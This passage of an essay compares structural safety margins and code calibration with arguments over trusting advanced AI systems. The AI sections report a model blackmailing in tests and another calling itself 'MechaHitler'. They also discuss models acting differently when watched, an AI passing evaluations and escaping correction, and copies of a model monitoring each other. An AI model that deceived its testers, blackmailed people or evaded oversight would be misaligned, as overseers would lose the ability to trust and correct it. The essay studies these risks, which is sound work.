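|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 500 | 100 | 100 | 2 | 3.54 | 2 in 10,000 |
| 1,000 | 500 | 100 | 200 | 2 | 2.24 | 1.3% |
| 1,291 | 500 | 100 | 200 | 2.58 | 3.54 | 2 in 10,000 |
| 750 | 500 | 50 | 50 | 1.5 | 3.54 | 2 in 10,000 |

Galambos explains that code writers traditionally took the ratio of a low value for the resistance to a high value for the load, so the factor in a code is usually not the ratio of the means. Suppose they choose a load effect that has only a 5% chance of being exceeded, and a resistance that 95% of ties exceed. In the first row of the table, these are 664 and 836 kN, a ratio of 1.26. In the second row the ratio is only 1.01, a difference that the central factor does not show. Two engineers who both use "a factor of 2" may therefore mean quite different margins.

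The length of the structure's life also matters, because S here is the largest load effect during that life, and the worst storm in 50 years is likely to be worse than the worst in a single year. Freudenthal thought designing for an infinite life was as unrealistic as designing for no chance of failure.

### Separate factors for loads and resistance

In 1955, Soviet building regulations introduced limit state design, in which engineers check each limit state separately. Codes of this kind usually have separate factors for different loads and for resistance. In the American version, **load and resistance factor design**, the engineer checks that

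φR ≥ γ₁S₁ + γ₂S₂ + …

Here R is the resistance calculated from specified material strengths, and S₁, S₂ and so on are the effects of the specified loads. The load factors γ are mostly above 1, and the resistance factor φ is normally below 1.

Building codes applied separate factors to loads and resistance before statistics were used to set the values of those factors. The American concrete code of 1977 required 0.9 times the bending resistance to exceed 1.4 times the effect of the structure's own weight plus 1.7 times the effect of people and furniture. The less predictable load had the larger factor, but the National Bureau of Standards points out that committees had chosen such numbers more or less by subjective judgement.

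An engineer can use the reliability index to derive the resistance and load factors. The design point is the most probable combination of R and S at which the tie would just fail. When both standard deviations are 100 kN, this point is halfway between the means, at R = S = 750 kN. That gives a resistance factor of 750/1,000 = 0.75 and a load factor of 750/500 = 1.5. A designer who uses these factors will make a tie with a mean resistance of 1,000 kN, and so a β of 3.54, without calculating any probabilities.

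For the less predictable load, the tie with the same β has a mean resistance of 1,291 kN. Its design point is at 1,132 kN, so the load factor rises to 2.26 and the resistance factor to 0.88. Most of the margin is now on the load, which is the main source of uncertainty. In Vrouwenvelder (2014), in *Reliability based structural design*, the same calculation appears as a relatively simple way to derive the partial factors of European codes. (Here both factors multiply mean values. A code that specifies high loads and low strengths needs less extreme factors for the same β.)

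To use this method, code writers must first decide which β to aim for.

### Calibration to existing buildings

In the summer of 1979, Ellingwood and three other specialists in structural reliability met at the National Bureau of Standards to write one set of load factors for American buildings that would work for steel, concrete, timber, masonry and aluminium. They took their target reliability from existing practice, a process called calibration.

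They first designed typical beams, columns and walls on paper, following the codes then in force. For each one, they collected the best available statistics on its loads and resistance and calculated β. They looked at how β varied with the material and the type of load, picked targets close to the typical values, and searched for load factors that would give those targets.

The statistics described the largest loads in 50 years. A building's own weight averaged 1.05 times the value designers calculated, with a coefficient of variation (the standard deviation divided by the mean) of 10%. The coefficient was 25% for the load from people and furniture and 37% for wind. Where data were scarce, the team sometimes estimated the variation from the range that experienced engineers expected to contain nearly all values.

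The calculated β varied a great deal:

| Existing design | Main variable load | β |
|---|---|---|
| Steel beam | People and furniture | 2.5 |
| Reinforced concrete beam, bending | People and furniture | 2.8 |
| Reinforced concrete beam, shear, minimum shear reinforcement | People and furniture | 2.0 |
| Brick wall, inspected workmanship | People and furniture | 7.4 |
| Brick wall, uninspected workmanship | People and furniture | 4.7 |
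| Steel beam in Boston | Earthquake | 2.0 |
| Steel beam in Los Angeles | Earthquake | 1.5 |

The team chose a target β of 3.0 for a building's own weight combined with either snow or people and furniture, 2.5 for combinations with wind, and 1.75 for combinations with earthquakes. These targets correspond to failure probabilities of about 0.1%, 0.6% and 4% in 50 years, by the formula Φ(−β).

It is hard to see why people should accept a much higher risk of dying in an earthquake than under a load of snow, and the team did not claim that they should. They thought the low β for wind and earthquakes might be only apparent, because their calculations left out several things that help real buildings, such as walls and cladding that share the wind load with the frame. Structures also did not seem to be having problems as a result of the low β. The team therefore kept the lower values and left the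 profession to justify the difference or raise the factors.

The proposed rules included these:

- 1.2 × own weight + 1.6 × people and furniture
- 1.2 × own weight + 1.3 × wind + 0.5 × people and furniture
- 1.3 × wind − 0.9 × own weight, where the two counteract each other.

The structure that was wrongly accepted under permissible stress design fails the third rule. The factored tension at its base is 1.3 × 500 − 0.9 × 400 = 290 psi, but the material can bear only 200 psi, so the engineer has to change the design. In the second rule, the factor for people and furniture is only 0.5 because the worst storm in 50 years is unlikely to come when the floors are fullest.

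The team left the resistance factors to the committees for each material, which could also choose their own target β. The American load standard adopted the load criteria in 1982, and Ellingwood reports that they were essentially unchanged in the standard's 1998 edition.

### Calibration of American bridges

Engineers calibrated the bridge code in a similar way. The American Association of State Highway and Transportation Officials (AASHTO) published its load and resistance factor code in 1994, with a target β of 3.5 for a single member such as a girder. Dennis Mertz, a bridge engineer at the University of Delaware, explains the choice in ASPIRE's *AASHTO LRFD* (2008). Analysts calculated the reliability of a sample of bridges designed under the previous rules, and the code writers adopted the average probability of member failure, about 2 in 10,000, as the target.

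An earlier proposal, *Reliability Calibration of Bridge Design Code*, also based its target on designs that satisfied the code of its time. According to the paper, that code had produced safe bridges even though legal truck weights had greatly increased and maintenance had declined. This is some evidence that the old bridges had spare strength, though it doesn't show how much was left.

The data behind the new code were limited. According to Kulicki, Prucz and colleagues (2007), in *Updating the Calibration Report for AASHTO LRFD Code*, there were no reliable American truck data in the 1980s, so the analysts used a survey of 9,250 trucks in Ontario. The surveyors had tried to select heavy trucks, which probably biased the sample upwards by an unknown amount. The analysts treated the sample as two weeks of traffic. They used mechanics to calculate the largest bending moments and shear forces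 each truck would cause in spans of 10 to 200 feet, then extrapolated from those two weeks to the largest values in 75 years, a period almost 2,000 times as long.

The weight of the bridges raised a similar problem. Ontario's transport ministry supplied coefficients of variation of 4% for factory-made parts and 8% for concrete cast on site, but no report supported them. The analysts instead used 8% and 10%, from the National Bureau of Standards' work on buildings. Kulicki and colleagues also record that the project assumed maintenance would preserve each bridge's original strength and trucks would not get heavier.

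These assumptions matter because β depends heavily on rare loads. In the first worked case, the most probable failure occurs at a load effect of 750 kN, 2.5 standard deviations above the mean lifetime maximum. A two-week survey is unlikely to record a load effect close to that. Nowak and Iatsko (2017) recalculated the factors in *Revised load and resistance factors for the AASHTO LRFD Bridge Design Specifications* because the originals used statistics from the 1970s and early 1980s.

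### What the margin covers

The margin covers errors in dimensions and in theory, as well as weak steel and heavy loads. For a typical steel beam in bending, the National Bureau of Standards divides the uncertainty in resistance into three parts. The actual yield stress averages 1.05 times the specified value, with a coefficient of variation of 10%. The cross-section matches its handbook size on average, with a variation of 5%. In tests, beams bear an average of 1.02 times the load that theory predicts from their measured properties, with a variation of 6%.

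That last 6% is modelling error, the error left in the theory's predictions when engineers know the properties of the steel and the dimensions of the beam. The combined coefficient of variation is √(0.10² + 0.05² + 0.06²) = 0.127, or about 13%. A perfect theory of bending would reduce it only to 11%. Mechanics predicts the strength of steel beams so well that its errors are a small part of what the safety factor has to cover.

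The margin also absorbs some deterioration, whether or not the code writers allowed for it. If corrosion reduces the tie's mean resistance from 1,000 to 900 kN and both standard deviations stay at 100, β falls from 3.54 to 2.83, and less margin remains for an overloaded truck. The tie will very probably still hold, but its probability of failure rises from 2 to 23 in 10,000.

A safety factor gives little protection against a failure mode that the engineer has left out. Suppose an engineer forgets about buckling in the earlier example of the slender bar and applies a factor of 2 to the squash load of 100 kN. The allowed load is then 50 kN, almost twice the 26 kN at which the bar fails. A factor of 3 would still be too small, and a factor of 4 would be just enough for this bar but not for a more slender one. The yield stress statistics used to set the factor have nothing to do with how far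 the buckling load lies below the squash load.

Raising the safety factor also does little about gross errors, such as a misplaced decimal point or a missing row of bolts. Suppose one design in 1,000 contains an error that gives the structure a 50% chance of failing (the numbers are invented). This adds 5 in 10,000 to the average probability of failure, more than twice the 2 in 10,000 from ordinary scatter. If engineers raise the central factor from 2 to 2.5 and the standard deviations stay the same, the contribution from scatter becomes negligible. The 5 in 10,000 remains unless the larger factor happens to prevent some of the faulty designs from failing, so checking the drawings would help more.

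Engineers therefore rely on other protections. Vrouwenvelder lists errors in design, materials and construction among the hazards engineers can foresee, but says a meaningful connection between structural reliability analysis and the study of human error is still far away. In practice, quality assurance deals with errors separately. For hazards everyone has overlooked, engineers try to make the structure robust, so that losing one part, whatever the cause, does not bring down the rest.

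Scatter and error partly overlap. According to Kulicki and colleagues, the variations in weight that the bridge analysts borrowed included an allowance for human error. A slab poured a little too thick counts as scatter, but pouring it at twice the intended thickness is a gross error.

### Why engineers call the probability notional

The National Bureau of Standards calls Φ(−β) a "notional" probability when engineers don't know the exact distributions. It may help them compare two designs, but they should not read it as the fraction of structures that will fail.

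One reason is that the result depends on the shape of the curves far from their means, where there are hardly any data. Suppose that R and S are lognormal, which means that their logarithms follow the bell curve. The Bureau's approximate formula is then

β ≈ ln(μR/μS) / √(VR² + VS²),

where VR and VS are the coefficients of variation. For the tie in the first worked case, they are 0.1 and 0.2, so β is 0.693/0.224 = 3.10 and the probability of failure is about 1 in 1,000. (The exact calculation gives about 7 in 10,000.) The means and standard deviations have not changed, and a few dozen measurements could not settle which curve is right.

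The value of β can also depend on how an engineer sets up the calculation. The Bureau's report calculates β for a steel beam with a simple method that uses only means and standard deviations. Comparing the bending moment with the beam's resistance gives 3.97, while comparing the stress with the yield stress gives 4.28, although both describe the same failure. A more advanced method, which finds the design point and accounts for the distributions, gives 5.14. The corresponding failure probabilities range from about 4 in 100,000 down to about 1 in 7 million.

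Some calculated failure probabilities cannot be taken literally. The brick wall with a β of 7.4 would have a failure probability of less than 1 in 10 trillion, far smaller than the chance of a lorry hitting it. At the other extreme, Mertz reports that some existing short-span bridges have a calculated member failure probability of about 6 in 100, yet engineers do not consider them unsafe.

He also points out that the bridge calibration concerns single members. When one ductile girder starts to yield, the deck can pass load to neighbouring girders, so the probability that a whole bridge fails is usually much lower than the calculated probability for one girder. Engineers have plenty of test data on members but very little on the failure of complete bridges.

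Vrouwenvelder argues that data are too scarce for a frequency interpretation to make sense, and that engineers should treat these probabilities as degrees of belief, which they can revise after inspecting the structure. Read this way, the probabilities have a clear meaning, but they are not a forecast of how many bridges will collapse.

### Does the margin come from theory or experience?

Code writers chose the new factors to match old designs, so one can argue that probability theory added very little beyond a new way to express existing practice. The old designs had a satisfactory record because generations of engineers had adjusted their factors after successes and failures. *Historical Notes on Structural Safety* (Randall, 1973) describes a "wealth of experiences" behind the factor of safety. Galambos judged the failure probability of the American steel rules acceptable because nobody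 had made serious and consistent complaints about them. Mertz thinks the new bridge code has made safety more uniform across members, but that the level of safety is still relatively subjective because it comes from a practice based on subjectively chosen factors.

The other reading is that experience was not enough. Engineers could not learn from a record of sound buildings why two roofs with the same factor carry different risks, or how large the factors should be when wind counteracts weight. They needed mechanics to convert loads into bending moments, and probability theory to compare the variability of snow loads with that of steel strength. Ellingwood accepts that judgement works well while technology is stable or changes slowly. But he argues that revising factors by experience alone, as engineers traditionally did, no longer works when design and construction methods change quickly,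 because the mistakes made through trial and error may be unacceptable.

Each reading is right about part of the process. Engineers set the overall level of safety mostly from experience. They used theory to decide how to divide the margin among loads and materials, and how to apply it to a structure that nobody had built before.

Experience also makes the notional probabilities more useful. If analysts assume the wrong probability curve for wind loads, they will miscalculate β for the old buildings, but they will make much the same mistake when they choose factors for new ones. As long as the new buildings resemble the old, much of the error cancels out. It would not cancel if a code writer required a failure probability of 1 in 10,000 without comparing against old buildings.

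In principle, engineers can set the target without a record of satisfactory designs. Vrouwenvelder describes choosing the design that minimizes the cost of building plus the probability of failure multiplied by the cost of failure, with a further limit to protect human life. But this calculation requires a realistic probability, and a notional one may be wrong by a factor of a hundred. The European code sets a standard β of 3.8 for a life of 50 years, raised to 4.3 where the consequences of failure are high and lowered to 3.3 where they are low. Vrouwenvelder notes that these values should in theory depend on the cost of extra safety but don't, and he considers the choice of target still unsolved. Anyone setting a margin for something without a record of satisfactory designs, such as a new kind of AI system, would face the same difficulty.

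A good record can show that the old margins were large enough, but not whether they were larger than necessary. Ellingwood's team raised the possibility that they were too large for ordinary floor and snow loads, where β was higher than for wind. Engineers could find out by gradually reducing the factors until structures began to fail, and to some extent they did this unintentionally as they lowered factors over the previous century.

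Even for bridges, the record covers only some sizes. The AASHTO calibration considered spans of up to about 60 metres, a range that includes many thousands of bridges. Far too few bridges have a main span like the 1,420 metres of the Huajiang canyon bridge for anyone to calibrate a margin from their record alone, so engineers designing them depend much more on mechanics, wind-tunnel tests and measurements of the actual materials.

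## The view that trained networks lack both theory and margin

Few bridges are as long as the one at Huajiang, so its engineers had to lean on mechanics. Many AI safety researchers think that whoever builds a very capable AI system will have neither a record of similar systems nor anything like mechanics. Their argument runs as follows:

1. Tests on a bridge tell engineers about loads they never applied, because a checked theory connects the two.
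2. People will use advanced AI systems in conditions that nobody can safely rehearse.
3. Nobody has a comparable theory of trained neural networks.
4. So a clean test record does not justify the trust in an advanced AI system that it justifies in a bridge.

This conclusion concerns only what the tests show, so someone can accept it without believing that the system is dangerous. Structural practice supports the first premise. The second is a forecast, and the third describes the current state of a science. The conclusion also depends on the unstated assumption that only a theory can justify applying test results to actual use. Most of the critics below dispute that assumption or the second premise.

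### What high-reliability engineers know before they build

Byrnes argues much of this case in *Are there lessons from high-reliability engineering for AGI safety?* AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means AI that can do roughly any intellectual work a person can. He lists what his former colleagues had before anyone relied on a device.

They had a specification, which might require a sensor to report a certain quantity every so many milliseconds, with no more than a stated amount of noise and drift. They also knew the environment, including temperatures, vibrations, loads and any adversaries who might interfere. Their models, which ranged from single components to the whole device, included how likely each component was to fail and what would happen if it did. In Byrnes's account, the margins come from these models, which show where a device needs spare strength, a backup part or regular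 inspection.

Engineers can calculate how an error in a beam's dimensions affects its sag. The bending stiffness of a rectangular beam is proportional to the cube of its depth, so a beam that is 1% too shallow sags about 3% more than planned under any load in the linear range. An engineer can also change one parameter of a neural network by 1% and rerun it to see how one answer changes, but she has no formula for the effect on its answers to all the questions people might ask.

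A space project might shake the device, spin it in a centrifuge, and expose it to vacuum, radiation, heat and cold, then compare the measurements with the models. Byrnes says that even then, nobody really counts on the device until it has passed a realistic full-scale test, if such a test is possible.

Byrnes then imagines an AI whose owner wants it to found a company and run it for decades, as Jeff Bezos did. When Bezos started Amazon in 1994, nobody could have specified how to run a modern cloud computing business, because the idea did not exist yet. Byrnes argues that such an AI would be worth so much because its task can't be specified in advance. A bridge designer can write down her specification, but nobody knows what the AI entrepreneur should be doing on a given afternoon ten years from now. The AI therefore fails the first two items on his list, a known specification and a known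 environment, whether or not there is a theory of how it works.

### Achiam's case for ordinary engineering practice

Byrnes was answering Joshua Achiam, who was OpenAI's head of mission alignment when the essay appeared. In 2021 Achiam wrote on Twitter that AI developers would "get there" by adopting the safety practices of other engineering fields. He called rejecting those practices wholesale one of the dumbest mistakes a group of otherwise very smart people had ever made. In 2022 he asked for a written specification, hundreds of pages long, of specific behaviours and acceptable error tolerances for each area of use.

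According to a commenter on Byrnes's essay, a large part of developers' safety work on systems like ChatGPT consists of writing a document on how the model should behave when someone asks for, say, a bioweapon or medical advice. The document grows as the models become more capable.

The charge of "wholesale rejection" is also unfair to at least some of Achiam's opponents. *Brainstorm of things that could force an AI team to burn their lead* calls for engineering norms closer to NASA's than to machine learning's. Byrnes regards the practices on his list as the bare minimum for getting a system to work the first time in a very new situation, but he thinks nobody knows how to apply them to AGI yet. The specification would presumably have to describe the AI's motivation or disposition rather than its actions, and he admits that he doesn't know what that would look like. He also makes the same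 charge against the AI companies, which he thinks lack the capability, culture and time for such work, and mostly lack the desire.

Byrnes argues that nobody has the models and tests to support a specification that only prohibits things, such as a requirement that the AI entrepreneur obey the law. If the AI follows the letter of a list of prohibitions, a smart system will find loopholes, however long the list. If it follows the spirit, the list could be one line telling it not to do bad things, and a 300-page version would be no easier to guarantee. Structural limit states are also in effect prohibitions, and they don't specify a bridge's every movement. They avoid this dilemma because engineers can state them as quantities, such as millimetres of sway, and calculate them.

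Another commenter suggests starting from hazards, as the accident researcher Nancy Leveson does. Engineers list the outcomes they want to prevent, then the system states in which events outside the system's control could cause those outcomes. To keep lightning from striking a device, for example, they design it so that it is never outdoors in a thunderstorm. Some hazards of AI systems can be prevented this way without any theory of networks. A program can't empty a bank account it has no access to, but an AI that runs a company needs that access.

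### High reliability on narrow tasks

Another reply to Byrnes is that he defines the problem too broadly. Vehicle engineers make individual cars reliable without solving every problem that cars bring to society. AI engineers could likewise aim for 99.99% success on narrow tasks, such as making a model withstand a certain kind of attack. Byrnes answered that such a figure holds only under the test conditions, as in his example of a car on a dry indoor track.

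Small losses of reliability build up over a long project, so the success rate per step has to be very high even without a distribution shift. If a project takes 10,000 steps and each succeeds 99.99% of the time, independently of the others, the chance of no failures is 0.9999^10,000, or about 37%. If unfamiliar conditions lower the success rate to 99.9% per step, the chance drops to about 1 in 22,000. This doesn't rule out useful work, because many failures would be harmless or easy to correct.

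Engineers often get a reliable system from unreliable parts by adding backups. One commenter with a background in high-reliability computing proposes doing the same for AI by running many copies of a system in a data centre, so that if 99.9% of them behave well, they can keep the rest in check. As an invented example, suppose that three copies review every risky action and each misses 0.1% of the bad ones. If they err independently, all three miss the same bad action once in a billion cases. If one in ten of each copy's misses comes from a weakness that all three share, that rises to about once in 10,000 cases, which is 100,000 times as often. Copies of one network have identical parameters, so shared weaknesses are likely. Using different models would help, but how much depends on how similar their training was.

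### Grown, not crafted

The third premise owes much to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), who published the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* in 2025. They claim that engineers failed at crafting AI and eventually succeeded in growing it. In a passage quoted in Understanding AI's *The case for AI doom isn't very convincing*, they write that computers became powerful enough to produce AIs by gradient descent (repeatedly making small adjustments to parameters to reduce error), without anyone needing to understand the thinking that developed inside. The book's online supplement, *Resources for Chapter 2*, adds that AIs therefore break many assumptions that people make about human inventions.

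MIRI's *The Problem* supports the claim by quoting Geoffrey Hinton, a founder of the field, who says that people designed the learning algorithm, which he compares to designing the principle of evolution, but don't really understand how the resulting networks do what they do. It also quotes Leo Gao of OpenAI, who thought in June 2024 that it was quite accurate to say "we don't understand how neural networks work". These quotes are good evidence of expert opinion at the time, though other researchers now think a theory is emerging.

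Engineers can set a safety margin for timber even though it is grown, as a trained network is, and no carpenter knows why a particular knot formed. They use a safety factor of 4 or 5 on the strength of small, defect-free samples. They can do this because they know which properties to measure, and because a timber beam obeys the same equilibrium equations as a steel one. The AI developer's problem is that no such law connects what she can measure in a network to what the network will do in new conditions.

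Without a law, it is hard to predict when a system will fail or to know how much margin it has. In a review of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Adler, a former OpenAI employee, discusses the book's comparison of AI with nuclear reactors. Reactor scientists know the exact neutron multiplication rate at which a chain reaction grows out of control. This rate is the average number of new fissions that each fission causes. Over 100 generations, a reaction shrinks to 37% of its size at a rate of 0.99 and grows to 2.7 times its size at 1.01. Operators can therefore tell how much margin they have. Adler points out that nobody knows the corresponding threshold for an AI system. The book calls the existing ideas about when AI will behave dangerously "folk theories".

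MIRI also claims that the machinery that could make a superintelligent AI dangerous is the same machinery that makes it work, so developers will find no separate "badness" circuits to watch or remove. Making a beam deeper increases its resistance and adds only its own weight to the load. If MIRI is right, improving an AI system's abilities also increases the harm it could do, so developers can't treat the two as separate quantities and take their ratio, as engineers do with resistance and load.

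### Conditions that nobody can rehearse

Yudkowsky and Soares divide the development of AI into the time before and the time after it becomes able to kill everyone. Engineers can test their methods only before that point, and the methods must then work on the first try after it. In a supplement to the book, which *A non-review of If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* reproduces, they compare this to making a co-worker called Bob the dictator of a country. Bob could first serve as mock dictator of a town, but the townspeople would be watching him and could still throw him out, so his good conduct there would be weak evidence of what he would do with an army. A model may likewise behave differently because it is being tested, unlike a beam.

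They write that a good theory of cognition would in principle solve the problem, because researchers could use it to predict an AI's state of mind when it has a real chance to seize power, and reproduce that state in the laboratory. But the theory would be untested in the conditions that matter, and an AI's mind may change a great deal as it becomes more capable. They acknowledge that space probes sometimes work on the first try, but credit this to robust tools and strong predictive theories, which they say AI lacks.

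A participant in the same discussion agrees that the two situations differ but asks whether the differences matter. The question is fair, because test results are always applied under somewhat different conditions. A machine built in America, for example, usually works in Australia. But people expect it to work there because they know what it depends on, and they know about relevant differences such as the mains voltage.

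Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, reject the division into before and after. They run Mechanize, an AI company whose critics say its work will destroy the world. People made cars and planes safe by releasing successive versions and correcting the faults, and they think AI is going the same way. They argue that OpenAI's models became far more controllable from GPT-1 to GPT-5 because the company released them, saw problems and patched them. They expect future AI systems to pass through a long middle stage when, like Microsoft today, they are hard to shut off but unable to take over the world. *Understanding AI* accepts that engineers grow AIs and can't make them predictably follow instructions, but doubts that one system could become powerful enough to kill everyone. It argues that wars and living organisms are too complex even for a superintelligence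 to predict, and that people could get advice from the second-best AI. If that is right, failures will stay survivable and people can go on learning from them.

Byrnes thinks that gradual progress doesn't help. If people fear that a nuclear weapon might ignite the atmosphere, they learn little by testing one with a tenth of the yield, then one with a fifth. Gradual testing does help when something visible changes before the failure and the engineer knows how to read it, as with buckling. The slender steel bar that fails at 26 kilonewtons passes tests at 5, 10 and 20, and those passes alone give no warning. But an engineer who also measures the bar's sideways bow sees it more than quadruple by 20 kilonewtons.

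The disagreement about AI is largely over whether such a warning sign will appear. One alignment researcher in the *non-review* discussion expects the tendency to act covertly to change continuously from one generation of models to the next, so developers would see it in lesser failures long before a catastrophe. He thinks a model is unlikely to hide its aims perfectly while still failing at other tasks. *If AI alignment is only as hard as building the steam engine* describes the opposite case, in which a much smarter AI passes the evaluations that caught its predecessor and escapes before anyone can correct it.

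The sign may also appear without helping. Another participant describes a loop in which a company notices a problem, reduces it until the model is usable, and then builds a more capable model whose remaining faults are harder to detect. Adler considers a scheme to catch a misaligned system early and switch it off, but notes that the scheme itself would have to work on the first try that matters. He is torn, because he feels such a scheme should be able to add some robustness.

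### Dickson and Omohundro on proof

If tests can't show that an AI system is safe, mathematical proof might. Steve Omohundro and Max Tegmark propose that people defend themselves against powerful AI by building systems with proofs of safety. Andrew Dickson objected that nobody will get strong proofs about what AI systems do in the physical world. At best, he thought, people might get guarantees about rough approximations of that behaviour over short periods. Physics, chemistry and biology don't supply anything like a complete set of symbolic rules. Engineers can calculate how likely a bridge is to fail, but Dickson stressed that this is an estimate, based mostly on past results.

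Omohundro replied that the world has about five million bridges and that collapses are rare enough to make the news. Engineers have equations and tables of material properties, and they know when their models are valid. He would write their design rules in Lean, a language in which a computer can check proofs. An AI could then design a bridge and attach a proof that the design follows the rules, and anyone could check the proof without trusting the AI. He also thinks that known physics covers everything in ordinary experience, and that each engineering field can base its models on that physics.

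Structural engineering partly supports each of them. The safe theorem is a proof about physical structures, and it holds for spans that nobody has tested. But it holds only if the steel is ductile and nothing buckles, and engineers have to establish those conditions by measurement. Dickson is right that the failure probabilities are estimates, and engineers themselves call them notional.

A critic of Omohundro pointed out that design rules work for people who want the bridge to stand, but someone who wanted it to fall could follow every rule and look for failures the rules don't prevent. Bagi's example of blocks that topple even though a computer analysis could find them balanced makes this easy to believe. Omohundro agreed that current practice would not withstand powerful adversaries. He wants proofs that cover every attack a specified class of adversaries could make.

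To write such a proof, someone must first choose what to model. After a container ship lost power and brought down the Francis Scott Key Bridge in Baltimore, the debaters asked whether anyone could have proved that the ship would keep its power. The proof is trivial if the model is a circuit diagram, where power sources never fail, but impossible at the level of basic physics. Omohundro answered that engineers can still bound the probability of a failure and limit the damage, for example by having tugboats guide risky departures. This is sensible, but engineers already do it using estimates.

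The two men's views on neural networks are closer than they first appear. Omohundro said that formal methods might someday detect bad thoughts in huge networks, but that he was not proposing this. He wants to protect software, hardware and institutions from attack by AI, and to let untrusted AIs produce work that people can check. This does not refute the third premise, but it makes the premise matter less wherever people can state exactly what they want, as they can for a bridge design or a piece of code but not for the decisions of Byrnes's entrepreneur.

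### Whether the pessimistic case can be tested

Barnett and colleagues also object that observation can't refute Yudkowsky and Soares's theory if it predicts nothing about earlier systems. The theory is that AIs trained by anything like current methods will have alien preferences and will kill everyone once they can. Yudkowsky and Soares do cite examples from existing models, such as Claude Opus 4 resorting to blackmail and Grok calling itself "MechaHitler", but Barnett and colleagues consider this behaviour rare, and human rather than alien. Yudkowsky and Soares discount friendly behaviour because developers trained the models to show it. Barnett and colleagues reply that, by the same reasoning, a colleague who brings cookies to the office might be planning to poison everyone.

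The complaint is reasonable when applied to the prediction of doom. If a hostile AI would act friendly until it could win, then an AI's friendliness now is no evidence for or against the theory. The four-step argument doesn't predict a catastrophe, however, and a critic could refute its third premise by producing a theory that correctly forecasts how networks behave in new conditions. In the *non-review* discussion, one defender of the book named results that would shift his expectations: near-zero failure rates on safety tests, or a full explanation of GPT-2 Small, a 2019 language model that is tiny by current standards. He conceded that the explanation probably wouldn't change his overall view, which gives Barnett and colleagues some support.

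People trust the colleague with the cookies because they already know a great deal about colleagues, just as the doctors already knew a great deal about contrast agents. Barnett et al. think that training supplies similar knowledge about AI. They argue that evolution could shape human motives only through the genome, whereas gradient descent adjusts every parameter that determines behaviour, so developers should get roughly what they train for. This is a reason to expect ordinary behaviour in conditions like those of training, but a weaker reason to expect it elsewhere, and models do behave strangely when users write prompts designed to make them break their rules.

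Barnett and colleagues dismiss those cases because they see no reason to expect that superintelligent AIs will face inputs chosen to cause trouble. But an AI that ran a company would deal with competitors and fraudsters, who would have good reason to look for such inputs.

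## The view that dependable engineering came before theory

People relied on stone arches, sailing ships and steam engines long before anyone could explain them. Some AI researchers therefore think that engineers usually earn trust by building things, watching them fail and correcting the faults, and that theory comes later. This view conflicts with the pessimistic argument, which depends on the premise that only a theory can justify relying on a machine in untested conditions.

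### Rahimi and LeCun on alchemy

In December 2017 the Google researcher Ali Rahimi, accepting an award at NIPS, a major machine learning conference, said that machine learning had become alchemy. Synced's *LeCun vs Rahimi* reports that he credited alchemists with discovering metallurgy, glass-making and various medicines, though they also believed that they could turn base metals into gold. He worried that AI systems were starting to govern healthcare and public debate, and he wanted such systems to rest on "verifiable, rigorous, thorough knowledge".

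Yann LeCun, then Facebook's director of AI research, replied the next day in *My take on Ali Rahimi's "Test of Time" award talk at NIPS*. He called the comparison insulting and wrong, because engineering artifacts have "almost always preceded the theoretical understanding". He gave five examples:

- the lens and the telescope came before optics
- the steam engine came before thermodynamics
- the airplane came before aerodynamics
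- radio and data communication came before information theory
- the computer came before computer science.

He explains this by saying that theorists prefer simple phenomena and take up a complex one only once it matters in practice. He also thought that insisting on theory had already done damage. Researchers had abandoned neural networks for more than ten years, although the networks worked well, because nobody could guarantee that training would converge. He compared this to looking for car keys under a street light when you know you lost them somewhere else. Windows on Theory's *Looking for car keys under the streetlight* answers that to understand the terrain, it makes sense to start where the light is good and work outwards.

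The steam engine is a good example. Quanta Magazine's *The Uselessness of Useful Knowledge* describes how the laws of thermodynamics emerged only after a long period of building and improving engines. It adds that people sailed ships for millennia before anyone wrote down the equations of fluid flow. The computer is a weaker example, since Alan Turing described a universal computing machine in 1936, before anyone had built an electronic computer.

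Rahimi replied within hours in *Response to Yann LeCun*, agreeing that alchemical methods are important and speed everyone up. He wanted "simple experiments and simple theorems" rather than mathematics for its own sake, because newcomers find the field mystifying when researchers discuss only entire models and not small building blocks. Pulling a steel coupon is a simple experiment of this kind, and its result is useful to anyone designing with that steel.

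LeCun liked the idea but doubted that simple theorems specific to neural networks exist, just as no general formula gives the motion of three bodies under gravity. Navigators instead calculate a spacecraft's path numerically before launch. An AI developer can similarly run her network on any input she can write down, but she can't test it on inputs she hasn't thought of.

LeCun and Rahimi were partly discussing different things, since LeCun was defending the invention of methods without theory and Rahimi was worried about people depending on the results. Nguyen addresses dependence in *The Role of Rigor in Artificial Intelligence*, writing that aeronautical engineers test and monitor systems that obey well-understood constraints, whereas in AI, testing and monitoring substitute for understanding. He notes that medicine gets reliable outcomes with only partial knowledge of how treatments work.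 Medicine is a better precedent for LeCun's side than the telescope, because patients' lives depend on it. The precedent is limited, though, since doctors test a drug on people much like those who will take it.

### Cathedral builders' rules of proportion

People have built arches for about 6,000 years, but engineers began applying scientific theory to them only in the nineteenth century. Huerta describes the rules that master builders used before then. In one late Gothic manuscript, the span of the choir is the basic measure for a church. The walls should be one tenth of the span thick and the buttresses three tenths deep. Masons then derived the sizes of the ribs and window bars from the thickness of the wall.

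Another rule set the depth of a buttress using only a drawing. The mason divided the inner curve of the arch into three equal parts, drew a straight line from one of the dividing points to the nearer foot of the arch, and extended the line by its own length. The end of the line marked the outer face of the buttress. For a semicircular arch, this makes the buttress a quarter of the span deep. For a pointed arch whose two sides each have a radius equal to the span, it gives 23%. Pointed arches push outwards less, so the rule doesn't make buttresses much too deep or much too shallow.

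These rules work at any size because the stability of a buttress, like that of an arch, depends on its geometry. Suppose a vault pushes outwards on a rectangular buttress with a force H at height h. The push tends to topple the buttress about its outer edge with a moment Hh. If the buttress has weight W and depth d, its weight resists with a moment Wd/2. If a builder doubles every dimension, h and d double, while H and W become eight times as large because both come from the weight of stone. Both moments are then sixteen times as large, so their ratio doesn't change. The strength of the stone doesn't enter this calculation, and the stresses in old masonry are usually too low for it to matter.

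Huerta argues that it is unreasonable to think an incorrect method produced buildings that have stood for centuries. That argument is weak by itself, because nobody can count the buildings that fell and disappeared. His mechanical argument is much stronger, since it explains why the proportions work and roughly where they stop working. A mason who knew only the rule could not have known that it would fail for long beams.

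### How many early iron bridges failed?

Nineteenth-century builders also applied old methods to a new material. *Collapse of Ashtabula Bridge on December 29, 1876* (Gasparini and Fields, 1993) reports that, for the iron railway bridge at Ashtabula, Ohio, a master builder used procedures developed for wooden trusses.

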